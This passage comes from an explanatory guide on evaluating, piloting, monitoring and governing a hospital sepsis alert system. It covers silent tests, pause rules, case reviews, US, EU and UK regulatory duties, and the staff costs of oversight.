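3. Has anyone tested it at a hospital that had no part in developing it?
4. Did the test include consecutive patients, or only clear-cut cases?
5. Did the software see anything that staff recorded after they had recognised the problem?
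6. What are the results at the threshold we would use, and for each age group, sex and ethnic group?
7. What happens when a blood result is late or missing?
8. May we keep the raw scores, share them with other hospitals and publish what we find?

Several of these come from *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026), though they apply equally to older kinds of model. The fifth concerns what the primer calls temporal leakage. A sepsis model that is given antibiotic orders will look excellent on old records, because doctors placed those orders when they already suspected sepsis. If the product is a language model, the department should also ask how often its answer changes when it is given the same case again.

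*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a set of FDA slides, lists what the agency recommends that sellers disclose if they want their software to fall outside the definition of a device. The list includes the inputs the software needs, the data behind it, the results of clinical validation, and anything unknown about the patient that matters to the recommendation. A buyer can reasonably ask for the same information about software that is a device.

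### A silent test on local patients

In a silent test, a frozen version of the software runs on live data while clinicians cannot see its output (*STEP*, 2026). *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such tests published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUROC, and far fewer checked the output against what was actually wrong with the patients. No formal guidelines exist for silent tests, and Adelaide University, the reviewers' own university, says in *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some of the tests used measures with no clinical value.

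Even a small test can find errors, as one at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta did. *Development to implementation to evaluation* (Morrison, Overley and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sorts patients with suspected sepsis into four groups by their vital signs and, for one group, suggests a different intravenous fluid. The team ran the software silently on 25 patients and repeated each calculation outside the record system. In four cases a vital sign was missing, and the software had filled in a zero and classified the patient anyway. The team corrected this, checked 25 more patients and found no errors. It also created 15 simulated patients to confirm that the alert appeared only when it should.

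Twenty-five patients is a rather small sample. A fault that affects one patient in 20 has a 28% chance of being absent from it (0.95²⁵), but only a 5% chance of being absent from a sample of 60. The Emory software would also still accept impossible numbers, such as a heart rate typed as 8 instead of 80, and use them in its calculation. The surgical department should therefore include some deliberate typing errors among its simulated patients.

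Its silent test has three parts:

| Part | What it measures | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The frozen version runs on three years of old records, with about 120 deaths | Sensitivity, to within about 7 points | Flags at least 70% of patients who died, six hours or more before death |
| The same version runs silently for three months, on about 500 patients | Number of alerts, late or missing data | Between 43 and 71 alerts |
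| Staff recalculate 60 of the live scores by hand | Errors in the connection to the record system | No unexplained mismatch |

The old records are necessary because only about ten patients will die during the three live months, enough to estimate sensitivity to within 25 percentage points at best. With 120 deaths, software that really catches 80% of them in time will almost never fail the first test, and software that catches 60% will almost never pass. The six-hour limit matters because many accuracy reports count an alert ten minutes before a cardiac arrest as a success, though it is of little use to the patient. The live months are also necessary because old records include results that arrived too late for the software to have used them at the time.

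Staff should review the silent alerts after patients have gone home. A reviewer who sees a worrying score before then will rightly call the ward, and the alert will then affect the patient's care.

*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) stresses that a pass does not justify switching the alert on. No clinician has acted on an alert yet, so the department does not yet know how staff will respond or whether patients will benefit. The paper also calls for a named clinical owner and a named technical owner at each step, a way to return to the previous arrangement, and a written list of unresolved risks. Here the owners are a consultant surgeon and a member of the hospital's data team, and the seller has no vote.

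### A staged start

The department first pilots the system on one of its four wards for two months. The ward will receive only nine or ten alerts in that time, which is enough to find out whether the message reaches the right phone, whether the nurse understands it and what happens when the doctor is in theatre, but too few to measure anything else. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review about women's health, recommends using such a pilot to examine delays, alert routing, failures and reasons for overrides before running a study with a concurrent comparison group.

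Emory's team found a routing problem of this kind. Their first design would have interrupted doctors who used standard order sets that happened to include the fluid, so they replaced it with a prompt that appears only when a doctor orders the fluid directly.

The other three wards start together on the date the network has drawn. Staff keep using their usual early warning score throughout, so they can rely on it when the software fails.

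### Checks at one month, one year and five years

| When | What the department looks at | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| One month | Every alert (about 19), read individually | Faults in delivery, confusing messages, obvious overload |
| One year | About 228 alerts, a blinded review of overrides, near misses, suspected harms | The share of alerts that staff answer within 30 minutes, to within about 6 points |
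| Five years | The network's figures on deaths within 30 days, the registry's on later outcomes, the log of versions | Whether patients did better, if enough departments took part |

At one month, there are too few alerts for percentages to be of much use. If staff answered 60% of 19 alerts promptly, the true rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 82%. Reading each alert is more useful because it can reveal failures. If one message in ten fails to reach anybody, the department has an 86% chance of seeing at least one failure among 19.

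At one year, the department checks whether the alert could plausibly be helping. If staff respond to only a third of alerts, or the review finds that they override good advice and follow bad advice, the department can fix the problem without waiting for mortality figures. For comparison, clinicians at Emory dismissed 26.3% of 1,378 alerts, though a raw override rate cannot show whether they were right to. The department also tests whether nurses still recognise a deteriorating patient on shifts without the alert. It should interpret a fall in the software's measured accuracy cautiously, because treating flagged patients changes the data. It sends its death count to the network and draws no conclusion from that count alone.

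By year five, the department will probably have had several versions of the software and many new staff, and it will have to decide whether to renew. If the network's two-year comparison shows 20% fewer deaths, the 95% confidence interval will run from about 7% to 31% fewer, and the decision to renew is easy. If it shows 3% fewer, the interval will run from about 16% fewer to 12% more. That result is compatible with a worthwhile benefit and with a small harm, so the department should agree in year one how it will respond to such a result. A sensible rule would be to renew one year at a time, and only while the network continues to count deaths.

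During year five, the department can run a replacement product alongside the current one without showing the new product's output to clinicians. This doesn't affect patients' care, and it lets the department test the product before signing a new contract instead of relying on the vendor's marketing.

### Rules for pausing, changing or stopping

Before launch, the department writes rules for when to switch the system off, because people who have spent a year installing it are badly placed to make that decision.

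| What happens | What the department does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs or blood results stop reaching the software for an hour | Switches the alerts off and relies on the ordinary score until the data return | Nurse in charge |
| A wrong or missing alert contributes to serious harm, and the fault could recur | Pauses the software the same day | Clinical owner |
| Alerts exceed eight a week for two months, about twice the expected number | Tests a new threshold silently, then changes it | Both owners |
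| Staff answer fewer than half of alerts within 30 minutes for three months | Changes the routing or staffing, and stops the software if three more months bring no improvement | Head of department |
| The seller changes the model, the threshold or the inputs | Repeats the 60 hand calculations and runs both versions side by side for two weeks | Technical owner |
| The treatment that the alert prompts becomes unavailable | Pauses the alert | Clinical owner |

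The last rule comes from Emory's experience of pausing its trial from October 2024 to March 2025 because of a national shortage of intravenous fluids. The rule on updates follows *Corticosteroids in septic shock*, which warns against letting sepsis software change continuously without a new evaluation each time. Two weeks is long enough to see whether the new version flags very different patients from the old one, but too short to show whether it flags the right ones, so the technical owner should also run the new version on the old records.

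A rule based on deaths is also worth having, but it protects patients less than it appears to. Suppose the department expects ten deaths a quarter and pauses the software if 18 or more patients die.

| True change in the death rate | Chance of a pause in any one quarter | Chance of at least one pause in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 6% |
| 20% more deaths | 6% | 23% |
| 50% more deaths | 25% | 69% |
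| Twice as many deaths | 70% | 99% |

The rule would detect a very large rise in deaths fairly quickly, but it would probably miss a system that caused eight additional deaths a year. A lower limit would cause frequent needless pauses. With a limit of 14, for example, a harmless system would trigger a pause in about one of every seven quarters. The other rules therefore have to provide most of the protection.

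### Reviewing a case of suspected harm

A patient of 71 is recovering from bowel surgery. Her nurse thinks she looks unwell at 2 a.m., checks the screen, sees no alert and decides to wait. At 7 a.m. the patient's blood pressure collapses. She has an infection in the abdomen, goes to intensive care and survives. (The case is invented.)

The department reviews every such case in the same order:

1. The technical owner saves the scores, the inputs with their arrival times, the software version and a record of who opened what. Some of this may disappear within weeks.
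2. Two clinicians from another department read the notes up to the point where the patient got worse, with the software's output removed, and write down when they would have called a doctor.
3. The technical owner recalculates the score from the data the software had, and again from the data it should have had.
4. The reviewers talk to the nurse and doctor about what they saw and what they made of it.
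5. The reviewers grade the software's contribution as unlikely, possible or probable, and say whether the same thing could happen again.

Here the recalculation shows that a blood result had been waiting in the laboratory system for three hours. With that result included, the score would have crossed the threshold at 1 a.m. The nurse's decision to wait is what Faruq and Deoras call an error of omission, a failure to act because no prompt came. The department fixes the laboratory connection and tells every ward that the absence of an alert does not mean a patient is safe. It also looks for other patients whose results were late that month, because a near miss with the same cause is as informative as the case that went wrong.

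A single case review can be enough to stop a system if it finds a clear fault that is likely to recur. But the department can't learn from case reviews whether the alert helps on average, because they usually miss its benefits. When an infection is caught early and the patient goes home as expected, there is usually nothing to prompt a review. Suppose one alert prevents ten deaths a year and causes two, while another prevents none and causes two. Reviewers would find two deaths in each department, even though the first alert saves a net eight lives a year.

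Reviews can also miss harm. If 228 alerts a year take doctors away from other patients, and one of those patients dies because a doctor came 20 minutes late, the notes will probably show that the night was busy but contain nothing about the software.

### Who is obliged to monitor

Most of this plan is voluntary. In the United States, the January 2026 guidance on decision support, which replaced a 2022 version, determines which software counts as a medical device. The invented alert clearly counts as one. Faruq and Deoras give almost the same example, software that uses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration, and they also count sepsis and stroke alerts as devices. One reason is that a clinician who must act at once has little chance to check the basis of the advice, which increases automation bias.

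FDA is less strict about software whose advice is not for immediate care. It intends to enforce its device rules for software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time readings to guide immediate care. It does not intend to enforce them for software that uses ordinary clinical data to estimate a patient's risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, if the software meets the other conditions. A department that buys such software cannot count on device regulation to make the seller monitor its performance, so the department's own checks matter more.

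The guidance does not tell hospitals to measure patients' outcomes, but Part 803 of the federal device regulations requires them to report individual harms. If a device may have caused or contributed to a death, the hospital must report it to both FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. It must also report serious injuries to the manufacturer. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that many AI devices have been tested mainly retrospectively. It asks how people measure these devices in real use, what should trigger a closer look, and how to feed clinical outcomes into updates. Comments closed on 1 December 2025, and the document states that it is not guidance, so it places no obligations on anyone.

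Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires a high-risk system to be designed so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system according to the seller's instructions, and suspend it and report if it appears to present a risk. The hospital must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, but a department studying five-year outcomes would need to keep them much longer.

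These duties are not yet in force. The law firm CMS gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that moved the dates, also lets the European Commission limit duties in the AI Act where device law already gives equal protection. It softened the existing duty on staff training too. Hospitals must now take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee a particular level.

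The 2028 duties may change again before they apply. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) reports that the Commission has proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI. The European Parliament was due to vote on revising the device rules in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

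Current EU device law comes closest to requiring manufacturers to assess a device's effect on patients' health. They must keep their clinical evaluation, which covers clinical benefit, up to date for as long as the device is in use. But the law defines benefit to include a positive effect on diagnosis or patient management, so a manufacturer can meet this requirement without counting deaths.

Great Britain has no counterpart to the AI Act. Regulations in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to run a surveillance system for their devices and to report serious incidents to the medicines and devices regulator. In England, the clinical safety standard DCB0160 requires hospitals that install health software to appoint a clinical safety officer and keep a hazard log. In its conditions for colonoscopy AI, NICE asked companies for evidence about later cancers, which is unusual for a public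 body.

| Who has the duty | What it covers | Patient outcomes or device performance? |
|---|---|---|
| US hospitals | Reports of deaths and serious injuries | Harm to individual patients |
| EU hospitals, from August 2028 for devices | Oversight, monitoring, logs, suspension | Performance and risk |
| EU manufacturers | Updated evidence on safety, performance and benefit | Both, but early measures can be enough |
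| British manufacturers | Surveillance and incident reports | Performance and individual harm |
| English hospitals | Safety officer and hazard log | Risk |

None of these duties requires a hospital to find out whether its patients live longer because of the software.

### Staff time and who pays

The hours below are assumptions, but a department can replace them with its own.

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
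| **Before launch** | |
| Seller's evidence and contract | 40 |
| Data connection and test on old records | 120 |
| Sixty hand calculations, 30 minutes each | 30 |
| Review of 57 silent alerts, 20 minutes each | 19 |
| **Every year afterwards** | |
| Monthly meeting of five people | 60 |
| Fifty case reviews, two reviewers, 45 minutes each | 75 |
| Override review | 50 |
| Two software updates | 60 |
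| Data for the network | 40 |

The total is 209 hours before launch and 285 a year afterwards, or about 1,630 over five years, which is roughly one person's full working year. Answering 228 alerts a year, at 15 minutes each, takes another 57 hours of clinical time annually. A department that cannot spare these hours should probably not buy the software, because the work that would reveal a fault is usually the first thing a busy ward drops.

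Record linkage cost £2.30 per person in the Scottish cholesterol trial. At that rate, long-term follow-up of 100,000 patients from ten departments would cost £230,000, or £4,600 per department per year over five years. Prices have risen since, and permissions and analysis cost extra, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of staff time.

Finding someone willing to pay is harder. The department bears the cost now, while any savings from healthier patients years later go mostly to insurers or the health service. Every other hospital can read the network's results for free, so each has a reason to let the others do the work. The seller can afford the assessment but gains little from an unfavourable result. *The silent trial*, a 2022 study of kidney scans in children, recommends that a clinical expert champion the project and secure the money. That may be enough for a three-month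 test, but the champion may well change jobs within five years.

A better arrangement is for the insurer or health service to pay the network directly, since it has the most to gain from knowing whether the alert works. Where that isn't possible, hospitals can write a follow-up fee into the purchase contract, which the seller pays to the network each year whatever the results. Under the contract, the network owns the data and the seller cannot delay publication. Ten departments buying together can insist on these terms much more easily than one can.
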